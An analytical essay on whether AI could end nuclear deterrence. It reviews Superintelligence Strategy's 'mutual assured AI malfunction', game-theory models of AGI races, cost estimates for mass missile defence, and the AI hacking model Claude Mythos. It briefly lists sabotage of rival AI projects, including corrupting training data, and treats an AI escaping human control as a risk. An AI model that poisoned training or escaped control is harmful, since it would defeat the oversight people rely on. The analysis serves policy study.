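*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from superintelligence, rather than from the limits of computers as Geist does, and asks how governments would react to it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data. They conclude that no great power would let a rival finish building a superintelligence, because the rival might then be able to escape nuclear retaliation.

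### From better researchers to superweapons

The paper distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most ways while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. It might have a cyberweapon that wrecks a whole country's power and water systems, electromagnetic pulse devices that burn out electronics, or much better drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also disregard its rivals' nuclear weapons, and would therefore control their fate.

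Subnuclear dominance would be less useful against a nuclear power than the term suggests. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one. Any claim that AI will end deterrence therefore has to rest on the strategic monopoly.

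Hendrycks and colleagues name four weapons that might undermine nuclear deterrence. Sensors could detect submarines throughout the ocean, an AI could locate every mobile launcher, a missile shield could stop retaliation, or a "fog of war machine" could hide a state's intentions and confuse its rivals. They give each about a sentence and don't explain how it would deal with false alarms, decoys or launchers that drive away. The missile shield is an odd choice because the paper also cites the Strategic Defense Initiative as evidence that an impermeable defence was unfeasible. The fog-of-war machine comes from Geist, who expects it mainly to help the side that is hiding.

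The list ends with "unknown unknowns", weapons that nobody can foresee today. These matter more to the argument than the named weapons, because Hendrycks and colleagues think of superintelligence more as a way to speed up all military invention than as a weapon. Their main route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which would be equivalent to a million researchers. Even if bottlenecks limited the overall speed-up to tenfold, a decade of AI progress would take a year.

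A recursion could also turn a small lead into a large one. The critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when they are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that the first to automate its AI research could leap ahead. If it started six months early and worked ten times faster, it would make five years' worth of progress at the old pace before its rival began. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that the leader could make such a lead last by interfering with its rival's AI development.

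Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued along these lines in 2024, using sensors and tiny drones as an example. The example is open to many objections, but his case doesn't depend on it. His strongest argument is that a vastly better researcher will find methods that today's experts can't name, so refuting the methods they can name settles little. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, speaks of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. Goldstein and Salib ask readers to imagine what the Allies could have invented in the Second World War with tens of millions of Robert Oppenheimers.

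This is a good reason to expect surprises, but a weaker reason to expect one that ends deterrence. Even a million researchers could not rehearse a disarming strike, and they would have to guess what the rival was holding back for a war.

### Old weapons and new hiding places

Goldstein and Salib reply that nuclear arsenals may resist AI partly because they are primitive. The first atomic bombs contained no computing equipment, and missiles can fly with technology familiar to a 1950s engineer. The weapons are dispersed and not networked, so an AI could not hack them directly, though it might still hack the systems that transmit launch orders.

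These features protect against different attacks. Old, unconnected electronics help against hackers but don't hide a silo or stop a warhead from hitting it. Dispersal helps against physical attack if the attacker can't find everything at once. Goldstein and Salib also mention a threat that needs no delivery system. A desperate state could hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it, hoping the resulting "nuclear winter" would ruin the attacker's climate too. Missile defences couldn't prevent this, but carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so a rival might not believe it.

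Fearon complains that debates about AGI can turn into "Calvinball", a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. If analysts may assume any capability that physics allows, there is no defence to discuss. Racing to build a superintelligence first would also make little sense, because no government could be trusted with it, including one's own. More practically, Fearon suggests some limits that would apply even to a superintelligence.

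Randomness is one limit on what an AI can predict. If a general picks a plan by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice, because the information it would need does not exist outside the room. The crew of a mobile launcher could choose its route the same way, although a satellite could still follow the launcher once it had set off.

Inventions also have to be turned into equipment. If an AI designs an excellent drone swarm, people must still build factories, settle disputes between departments, train crews and make thousands of small decisions about how to use it. Fearon thinks governments will remain slow at this, which gives their rivals time to respond. The argument is strong for anything that needs new hardware in large numbers, but weaker for software. It would also weaken if AI-controlled robots did much of the construction.

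Rivals could also respond in many ways. Fearon reports a suggestion to put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy submarine could follow them. Lake Superior covers only about a seventh of the patrol area in Stefanick's search calculation, so this would help more against pursuers than against better sensors. Other states might hide weapons on the seabed or in distant orbits. Fearon accepts that AI could make today's forces more vulnerable before such measures were ready, and that the measures could be dangerous. Fearon concludes that no attacker could be highly confident of success against a state with well-prepared forces, which is easier to defend than a claim that success is impossible.

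### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want any state to gain a strategic monopoly through AI. They expect rivals to prevent this by sabotaging that state's AI project before it succeeds, and they call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, which deters by threatening nuclear retaliation after an attack. MAIM instead threatens to wreck a project while it is under way.

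The sabotage would escalate in steps:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly corrupt the training data or the model, so that it turns out disappointing.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling or power of data centres.
4. Missiles hit the data centres or their power plants.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

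Large data centres are hard to protect from sabotage. Putting one underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and saboteurs could interfere during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think that MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers. They propose that these powers make it safer by agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance, building data centres far from cities and letting inspectors, or AI systems acting as inspectors, check what the computers are doing.

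MAIM, like the precautions discussed at RAND's 2017 workshops, requires only that leaders fear a superweapon, not that one be possible. Karl Mueller of RAND similarly argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that beliefs about who will reach AGI, and what it will do, matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state that thinks its deterrent is about to vanish may feel an overwhelming need to strike first.

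Leaders would therefore need to know how far a rival had got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and can't be photographed. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less computing power than they expected. Progress may also come too fast to detect or be spread over too many laboratories, and spying on a project looks much like stealing from it. A state could miss a rival's progress and let it win, or mistake a new cloud-computing service for a bid for superintelligence and start a needless war.

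METR's study of Anthropic suggests how hard the problem is. Even with the company's permission and internal data, METR could estimate the acceleration only roughly. A foreign intelligence service might see documents that Anthropic redacted, but it would lack most of those advantages.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work. Their better answer is that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice and respond. They also say the threshold for sabotage can be somewhat vague, since nobody seems willing to test the American nuclear threshold even though generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response.

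Other critics doubt the threat itself. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It adds that a state could block the attack if it finished its superintelligence in time. Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues, including Mueller, argue that a state may as well ignore the threat, because it would lose its AI programme whether it gave in or was attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the state to spend heavily on protection and would push it towards less risky methods. In doing so, they largely give up on deterring a determined rival and settle for slowing it down.

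Another difficulty is that both sides have nuclear weapons. Mueller thinks American and Chinese arsenals strongly discourage large attacks on either country's infrastructure, although small or deniable sabotage might stay below the threshold for retaliation. A state would probably bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres only if it expected its own arsenal to become useless soon against the rival's superintelligence. MAIM is therefore most likely to lead to missile strikes when leaders believe the strongest claims about AI.

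The contributors disagree about whether slower progress would help. Brundage sees the race itself as the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Her argument depends on openness as well as speed, and Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that ordinary arms control can provide that openness. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, and inspectors would have to see each side's secrets to tell them apart.

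### The atomic bomb as a precedent

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with nuclear weapons throughout. They begin with Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in 1933, who dismissed atomic power that year as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is possible, but the example is selective, since eminent experts also overestimated X-ray lasers.

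By the time the United States committed itself to building a bomb, physicists could describe how it would work and estimate its side effects. Before the first test, Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, and calculations put the real risk below that. Nobody can make similar calculations for the unknown weapons of a superintelligence. A closer parallel would be someone who disagreed with Rutherford in 1933, before Szilard had his idea. That critic could have said only that physics was moving fast and something might turn up, which would have been right but too vague to plan a defence around.

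The American nuclear monopoly lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. It didn't bring control over the Soviet Union, which blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The United States had few bombs at first, and its leaders were unwilling to start another world war. An AI monopoly might be more useful in one respect. Unlike a bomb, an AI can help to build its successor, so the leader might pull further ahead.

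In another respect, the owner of a superintelligence would start from a worse position than the United States did in 1945. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then, but Russia and China have them now, so the owner would have to remove their ability to retaliate to gain a comparable advantage. Its monopoly may also be short. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project helped to end the American nuclear monopoly, and Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax".

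The early nuclear age also tests the prediction that rivals will intervene. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These cases show that frightened people think about prevention, but the United States did not attack in either case. Hendrycks and Khoja offer American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a closer analogy, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. None of these examples involves a state attacking the most valuable project of a rival that could destroy its cities.

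### A formula for striking first

Economists and strategists have turned the argument into mathematics. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper from December 2025 that the author revised in May 2026, compares a race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a state considers a disarming strike that costs *I* to carry out. With probability *p* it succeeds and wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise the victim retaliates and the attacker loses *D*. The average result is

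*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*.

If the state waits, nothing happens and it gets zero. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

(*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*.

In the AGI race, *p* is the chance that the AI is safe, and *D* is the loss if it escapes human control. The first state to deploy it faces the same gamble as the nuclear attacker, but waiting has a different payoff. Tan assumes that if a state waits, its rival will deploy an equally risky AI. The waiting state then gets none of the prize but still suffers the catastrophe if the AI is unsafe, so waiting is worth −(1 − *p*)*D*. The same term appears in the payoff from deploying, so it cancels, and the state should deploy as soon as the prize exceeds *I*/*p*.

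With invented values of 10 for *I* and 1,000 for *D*, the smallest prize that justifies acting is:

| Chance of success, *p* | Nuclear first strike | Deploying AGI first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 122 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1,020 | 20 |

When confidence drops from 99 to 90 per cent, the nuclear threshold becomes six times as high. The AGI threshold barely changes, and doubling *D* would not change it at all. At *p* = 0.9, a state would deploy any AI worth more than 11, but it would lose on average unless the AI was worth at least 122. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

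The cancellation depends on the rival going ahead and on both sides suffering equally from an accident. It still happens if the loser of the race keeps a share *S* of the prize, but the threshold becomes *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*p*). At *p* = 0.9, a share of 25 per cent raises the threshold from 11 to 22, and a share of 45 per cent raises it to 111. At 50 per cent, the shares are equal and neither side gains by being first.

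Tan's contrast with nuclear deterrence needs a stronger assumption. Tan sets *S* close to zero because the first state with a working AGI would dominate the other in every domain, including militarily, and so would face no second strike. Fearon, Goldstein and Salib dispute whether AI can do this. If the loser's submarines survive, the loser keeps its territory and government. A winner that tried to seize them would then be back in the nuclear case, with *p* now meaning the chance that its AI could disarm the loser. The threshold is 10 at *p* = 1 and 122 at *p* = 0.9. By assuming complete domination, Tan in effect sets this chance to 1. The model can therefore show what follows if AI ends deterrence, but not whether AI will end it.

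However, a surviving nuclear arsenal would not remove the danger of a rival's AI accidentally escaping control, and it could not undo the damage if that happened. Tan's explanation of why governments might race despite a shared risk could therefore be right even if nuclear deterrence survives.

The formula is also a poor guide to how leaders decide, because it assumes that they care only about the average outcome. At *p* = 0.9, it favours a first strike for anyone who values victory at more than about an eighth of the loss. Bundy's "real political leader", for whom one lost city was too many, would surely refuse a 10 per cent chance of national ruin on those terms. A very large *D* can represent this reluctance, but then the answer depends on a number that nobody can measure.

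Small differences in belief can matter just as much. Suppose a state thinks its own AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80 per cent chance. It would then believe that deploying first reduces everyone's risk. In Tan's model, this "saviour premium" is worth 100 in the example above, ten times the cost of acting, so the state would deploy even an AI with no economic value. If both sides thought this way, each would race to deploy first, believing it was protecting the world from the other's AI.

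### Models that reach other conclusions

In a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, players weigh the perceived advantage of being first against the perceived risks of AGI. According to Tan's summary, both sides can settle into stable cooperation if the harm from an uncontrolled AI exceeds the advantage of being first. A larger catastrophe therefore encourages restraint in the RAND model, whereas in Tan's model it has no effect on when states deploy. Tan attributes the difference to timing. The RAND players decide whether to start racing, while Tan's players are already in a race and assume the other will continue. Whether fear of AI can stop a race therefore depends on whether each side thinks the other might stop.

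*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper from June, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In such a game, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if both act selfishly. For example, suppose each country gains 3 if neither sabotages the other's AI projects and 1 if both do, while a lone saboteur gains 4 and its victim gains nothing. Each then chooses sabotage, so both gain 1 instead of 3. Root likewise finds that cooperation brings the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

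Root's basic game looks like MAIM, except that the states do carry out sabotage, and both end up poorer. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat alone will usually keep the peace. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. In simpler games, repetition often helps cooperation because players can punish cheating in the next round. It may help less in a race that one side could win outright, since there might be no next round.

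Root's last model adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to other actors. These could give the United States and China a reason to cooperate, particularly on keeping the technology from spreading. That is closer to the 2025 RAND model than to Tan's, and it fits Fearon's view that both countries have more to fear from terrorists with AI-designed weapons than from each other's wonder weapons. Root assumes the wonder weapons, just as Tan assumes complete domination. Govind Pimpale instead proposes a concrete mechanism, based on cost, by which AI could defeat a nuclear arsenal.

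## Govind Pimpale's cost argument (2026)

In a June 2026 article, Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes how AI could end nuclear deterrence without any unforeseen invention. Pimpale argues that engineers already know how to build most of what a disarming strike requires, but that no state has built enough of it because it costs too much. Better AI would make it cheap for one state while its rival's costs stayed the same. A longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, contains most of the numbers.

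The scenario takes place between 2032 and 2038. It requires only AI that can do most office work and programming around the clock, while human engineers run the experiments. It doesn't require superintelligence or better robots.

### Six requirements

An attacker would have to meet six requirements at the same time:

| Requirement | What cheap engineering would add |
| --- | --- |
| Stop the rival from launching on warning, before the attack lands | Little. Missiles from nearby submarines can already arrive within about 10 minutes, and leaders would need at least 15 to respond |
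| Find and destroy its submarines | Radar and laser satellites to spot them, and underwater drones to follow them |
| Find and destroy its mobile launchers | The same radar satellites |
| Destroy its silos | More accurate warheads |
| Intercept whatever survives | Cheap interceptors on the ground and in orbit |
| Overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons | Warheads accurate enough to be very small, so that tens of thousands of people would die and not millions |

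Pimpale says these requirements have protected deterrence because meeting them is "prohibitively expensive", not physically impossible. That is plausible for silos and interceptors but doubtful for submarines. Money can buy more satellites, but they may not be able to find a deep, slow submarine. Money may not overcome the taboo either, since a president who fired hundreds of small warheads would still have started a nuclear war.

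Pimpale thinks the most feasible version is a surprise attack in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and many submarines are in port. The attacker would still probably miss something, so the plan depends on missile defence.

### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other side pays to neutralise it. Nitze's second condition for SDI used the same idea. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a state that builds a shield must spend $10 for every $1 its rival spends on missiles. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same, the shield costs 10 cents per dollar of missiles, and the rival can no longer overcome it by building more missiles.

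However, a fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut, and Pimpale forecasts a cut of only "an order of magnitude", or tenfold, by the mid-2030s. With the same starting prices:

| Change in costs | Interceptor | Missile | Spending on the shield per $1 of missiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $10 million | $1 million | $10 |
| Interceptor four times cheaper | $2.5 million | $1 million | $2.50 |
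| Interceptor ten times cheaper | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| Interceptor a hundred times cheaper | $100,000 | $1 million | $0.10 |
| Both ten times cheaper | $1 million | $100,000 | $10 |

A tenfold cut would therefore only make the two sides' costs equal, and the advantage would vanish if the rival obtained the same savings.

Equal costs might be enough for a much richer state. But Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about fifteen times the size of Russia's, so if price were the only obstacle, the United States could arguably already afford to outspend Russia ten to one.

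### Testing the tenfold claim

Pimpale bases the forecast partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Their research and development is mostly engineering work, and their administration is almost entirely office work, so AI could in principle do most of both. Production includes engineering but also welding, assembly and materials.

The table gives each category's share of costs, calculated from Rocket Lab's annual report and Firefly Aerospace's *Form 8-K* (2026). The last column assumes that AI removes 90 per cent of research and administration costs and half of production costs.

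| | Research | Administration | Production | Total becomes cheaper by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rocket Lab, 2024 | 28% | 21% | 51% | 3.3 times |
| Rocket Lab, 2025 | 33% | 20% | 48% | 3.4 times |
| Firefly, 2025 | 48% | 22% | 31% | 4.5 times |
| A company in between | 40% | 22% | 38% | 4.0 times |

Suppose the company in the last row makes a product for $100. Research and administration costs fall from $62 to $6.20 and production costs fall from $38 to $19, so the product now costs about $25. To get it down to $10, production costs would also have to fall by 90 per cent, to $3.80. Even if research and administration became free, production costs would have to fall by 74 per cent, which would be hard without better robots.

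The assumption about research and administration is generous. Firefly Aerospace spent $291 million on them in 2025, 42 per cent of it on pay and 26 per cent on materials. If AI cut that pay and the bill for outside contractors by 90 per cent, halved production costs and left other expenses unchanged, Firefly's total costs would fall by less than half.

Pimpale replies that the price of materials includes other companies' engineering. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Makers sell so few that the price of each has to cover a large share of the design and testing costs. If AI made suppliers' engineering cheap too, the savings would add up along the supply chain.

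This works best for parts made in small numbers, but the plan requires enormous numbers of weapons, and mass production spreads design costs across many units with or without AI. A $1 billion design programme adds only $10,000 to the price of each interceptor if 100,000 are made.

Pimpale also estimates that AI would cut the cost of ground-based interceptors by less than a factor of ten. The current American model cost $70 million in 2011, and Pimpale expects a future one to cost about $3 million. But Pimpale thinks a company like SpaceX could build the current model for a quarter of the price without AI, so AI accounts for about a sixfold cut. Each interceptor also needs a $21 million silo, and most of that cost is manual labour and materials. Including the silo, the total falls from $91 million to $24 million, or less than fourfold, although interceptors could share launch sites.

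Pimpale's estimate of what an interceptor's rocket would cost relies on a misreading of Rocket Lab's accounts. Pimpale starts from the company's 2024 cost of $5.7 million per launch and expects the interceptor's rocket to cost $1 to $2 million, partly because the $5.7 million supposedly includes research on future rockets. But Rocket Lab reports research separately. The $5.7 million is the $90.8 million cost of providing launch services divided by 16 launches, so most of the saving would have to come from production.

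### A hundred thousand interceptors in orbit

Pimpale also proposes a much larger version of Brilliant Pebbles, with 100,000 interceptors. Each would weigh a tonne and cost about $100,000 to make. The whole system would cost about $20 billion at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, or $170 billion at today's price of about $1,600 per kilogram. The $20 billion estimate depends heavily on cheaper rockets, which may arrive regardless of who leads in AI. Even $170 billion is much less than annual US defence spending, which is more than $800 billion.

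The harder problem, as with SDI, is that most interceptors would be out of range of any one launch. Pimpale assumes it takes 10,000 in orbit to stop one missile, so 100,000 could stop ten missiles fired from the same place. The physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) say in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that one Russian submarine carries 16 missiles with about 100 warheads in total. If the interceptors stopped ten of those missiles, the other six would still carry nearly 40 warheads.

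This makes the cost-exchange ratio much worse than the simple example suggests. At $200,000 per interceptor, including launch, the ability to stop one more missile from the same place would cost $2 billion. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a lower figure of just over 1,600 interceptors for one North Korean missile, or about $320 million. If the missile costs $70 million, the same as an American ground-based interceptor, the shield would cost between 5 and 29 times as much.

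Pimpale's best answer is that the shield only has to stop the missiles that survive the first strike. If 5 per cent survive, the rival must build 20 more, at a cost of $1.4 billion, for one more to survive. That makes the two sides' costs roughly comparable. But if the first strike missed one submarine, all its missiles would survive, and the cost ratio would favour the rival again.

Cheaper interceptors also don't help if they can't tell a warhead from a decoy. Lamb and Grego note that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seventy years without showing that it can intercept even one warhead under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack. They see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future, and Pimpale agrees that a defence against an intact arsenal is implausible. He and they disagree about smaller attacks,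 including the scattered retaliation that might follow a first strike. Lamb and Grego expect the current ground-based system, even with planned improvements, to be unreliable for the next 15 years against more than a few missiles with simple countermeasures.

Pimpale would identify the decoys by hitting every object with a laser pulse. The pulse would burn off a puff of vapour, which would push a light decoy slightly off course but hardly move a heavy warhead. SDI researchers studied this idea, but nobody has put it into service.

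### Time and secrecy

AI might design an interceptor quickly, but people would still have to build the factories and launch the satellites. Pimpale allows three to five years to build the missile defence and estimates that a state would need two to five years to break out once its AI lead was large enough. The main technical uncertainty is mass production, which depends on practical knowledge that manufacturers gain through experience and seldom write down.

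The United States would have to keep its AI lead throughout construction. Pimpale puts its current lead over China at about seven months. If China caught up in that time, it could begin making cheaper missiles when the United States was only about a fifth of the way through a three-year construction programme. Pimpale expects leads to grow as governments guard their secrets better and AI speeds up its own development. The argument is stronger for Russia, which has no comparable AI industry. Pimpale assumes Russia would rely on open models several years behind the best models, but the best open models now trail by months.

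A constellation of 100,000 interceptors would also be hard to disguise, since it would be about ten times the size of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. A rival that saw it going up would have good reason to disperse its launchers and send more submarines to sea. This is probably the most serious problem with the plan, because the easiest version of the attack requires an unsuspecting rival, and building the shield that makes the attack tolerable would give the rival years of warning.

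The rival's netting and decoys would also be cheap, although the decoys would need crews and maintenance. Pimpale estimates that the rival could cover remote roads with metal mesh and fabric within weeks or months, but argues that the leading state would find answers faster. Satellites with lasers might detect exhaust gases leaking through the mesh, which would force the rival to build sealed tunnels or run its launchers on electricity. By then the launchers would have lost their main advantage, the ability to hide cheaply on ordinary roads.

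The cost argument is reasonable, but it understates how quickly the rival could act. Mesh takes weeks, whereas the exhaust-detecting satellites would need more powerful lasers, better sensors and then a launch campaign. Pimpale concedes that many launchers would plausibly survive if the tunnels were finished in time.

### Whether arsenals only buy time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* raises similar objections to missile defence but is still pessimistic. According to the post, a nuclear arsenal mainly gives a state time to build better protection, and a state without advanced AI will not be able to use that time well enough. The United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI. Russia would eventually become economically irrelevant and might collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome.

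Pimpale also thinks delay helps the leading state in negotiations. If that state's advantage keeps growing, it can expect better terms next year than this year, so a weaker rival should accept a treaty early even if the terms look unfair.

The post's prediction about Russia amounts to a prediction of economic decline. The Soviet Union collapsed with its arsenal intact, and Russia still has a large one. Fearon's example of North Korea suggests that a poor state can remain secure for a long time. Even without advanced AI, such a state could use that time to build countermeasures if they are as simple as mesh and decoys. The prediction is more convincing over several decades, because a state whose automated factories kept multiplying might eventually afford even a very bad cost-exchange ratio.

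### Signs to watch for

Because Pimpale's argument gives prices, quantities and dates, observers can check its progress long before anyone considers an attack:

| What to watch | Recent level | What the plan needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of putting a kilogram into orbit | about $1,600 | about $100 |
| Cost of launching a small rocket | $5.7 million (2024) | $1 to $2 million |
| American ground-based interceptors | 44, at $70 million each | hundreds, at about $3 million each |
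| Interceptors in orbit | none in service | about 100,000 |
| American radar satellites for tracking vehicles | first launch planned for 2028 | continuous coverage |
| American AI lead over China | about seven months | several years |

The most useful early sign would be the price of something that changes little from year to year, such as a star tracker or a launch on the same rocket. If AI does most of the engineering at rocket companies by the early 2030s and these prices have fallen only threefold, the tenfold forecast will look wrong. Total research spending is a poor guide because it also depends on what a company is developing. Rocket Lab's rose by 55 per cent in 2025, while the company was developing a larger rocket.

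Prices would also have to fall much further in the leading state than in its rival. The AI lead may be the hardest thing to measure, for the reasons Arnold gave about MAIM and that the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also raises. A rival could still count satellites and interceptor sites without knowing how good the AI was.

So far the software is ahead of Pimpale's schedule. Pimpale expected AI to complete multi-day tasks independently in the early 2030s, and by late 2026 it often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Most of the hardware progress in that schedule has yet to happen.

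## Claude Mythos and the hacking of nuclear command systems (2026)

Unlike Pimpale's plan, which needs satellites, factories and interceptors, a cyberattack on a rival's nuclear command systems would mostly need software, where AI is improving fastest. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company did not release it to the public. Part of what analysts had discussed in the abstract now existed, but nobody has publicly shown that any AI could break into a nuclear command system.

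### Why experts are least certain about command systems

American nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems, Lalwani told 80,000 Hours. They include satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, warning radars, command posts on the ground and in aircraft, and the links that carry orders. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan 2025) reports that the Air Force alone owns over 100 of them. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, adds that a very large number of ordinary military networks feed into the nuclear ones or could connect to them. No existing model or simulation can capture the whole arrangement in a real crisis.

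AI would make little difference to some of these systems. An attacker may know exactly where a command bunker is, but a bunker 700 metres underground can survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and also the hardest to assess. Analysts studying submarines can start from the physics of sound in water, but no physical law limits how many mistakes programmers have left in a classified system.

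Secrecy keeps outside analysts from learning what software a system runs, how its links differ, or which parts are too old to use digital technology. It also hampers attackers, who have to practise on a copy that is only as accurate as their intelligence. They can't test malware on the real network, because a test that went wrong could look like the start of a disarming strike. The malware would probably also have to stay undetected in the target for a long time. If the owner found it, the attacker would lose access and might set off a crisis.

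But secrecy also means fewer people look for mistakes for the owner. Cryptographers trust a code after many experts have tried and failed to break it. A nuclear command system has presumably faced far fewer such attempts than a popular web browser.

The host of *Things That Go Boom*, a podcast from Inkstick Media, answers "yes" when asked whether American nuclear weapons could be hacked, because the weapons and their command systems all use computers. The programme describes a 2010 incident in Wyoming in which 50 missiles lost normal contact with their launch crews for under an hour. A loose circuit card caused it, not a hacker. The incident is decent evidence that a single fault can affect many missiles at once, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could disable an entire arsenal, since those 50 were about a ninth of the American ICBM force and the submarines were unaffected.

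### Orders that need no network

An attacker that cut every link between a government and its weapons would still have to worry about orders given in advance. Britain's letters of last resort to its submarine commanders are on paper, so hackers can't alter them, and their contents are secret, so an attacker can't count on an instruction to hold fire. The weak point is that a commander relies on outside signals to judge whether the country has been destroyed, and might mistake a long communications failure for its destruction.

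Accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system differ on whether it would have retaliated automatically or left the final decision to officers in a bunker. Either version relied on sensors and communications, so it would be easier to interfere with than written orders kept in a safe, and an error could have caused a launch as well as prevented one. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) discusses how such automation might affect the credibility of a state's nuclear threats.

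Hacking that delays retaliation is most dangerous to a country that relies on launching quickly. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia or China and the United States, so a state that plans to fire its silo missiles before they are hit could lose nearly all of them if it is delayed by half an hour. Submarines are much less exposed. On Stefanick's assumptions, which favour the hunter, the chance of finding all five of a rival's submarines within a week is about one in 78,000. An attacker that paralysed the rival's communications for that week would almost certainly still face armed submarines at the end of it.

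### What Mythos could do

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as able to find and exploit security flaws on its own in a very wide range of software. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their own software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, so an outside check was useful. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

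The model was seven months ahead of the trend, which would have produced a similar model by about November 2026. Anyone who already believed the trend should bring their forecasts forward by some months, but has no reason to think hacking has become a different kind of problem.

The difference between finding flaws and exploiting them matters more for nuclear systems than for commercial software. Owners of commercial software often leave known flaws unrepaired, so an attacker who is good at exploiting them can do a lot of damage without finding new ones. An attacker facing a classified network first has to learn what software is there and what is wrong with it, and the evidence about Mythos is weakest on this step.

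Mythos may also change less for nuclear states than for hospitals or water companies. *Anthropic’s Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026) was concerned with the barrier between state-level hackers and everyone else. But the most likely attackers of a nuclear command system are states that already employ expert hackers. AI would help those experts do more work faster, but they already have state-level skills.

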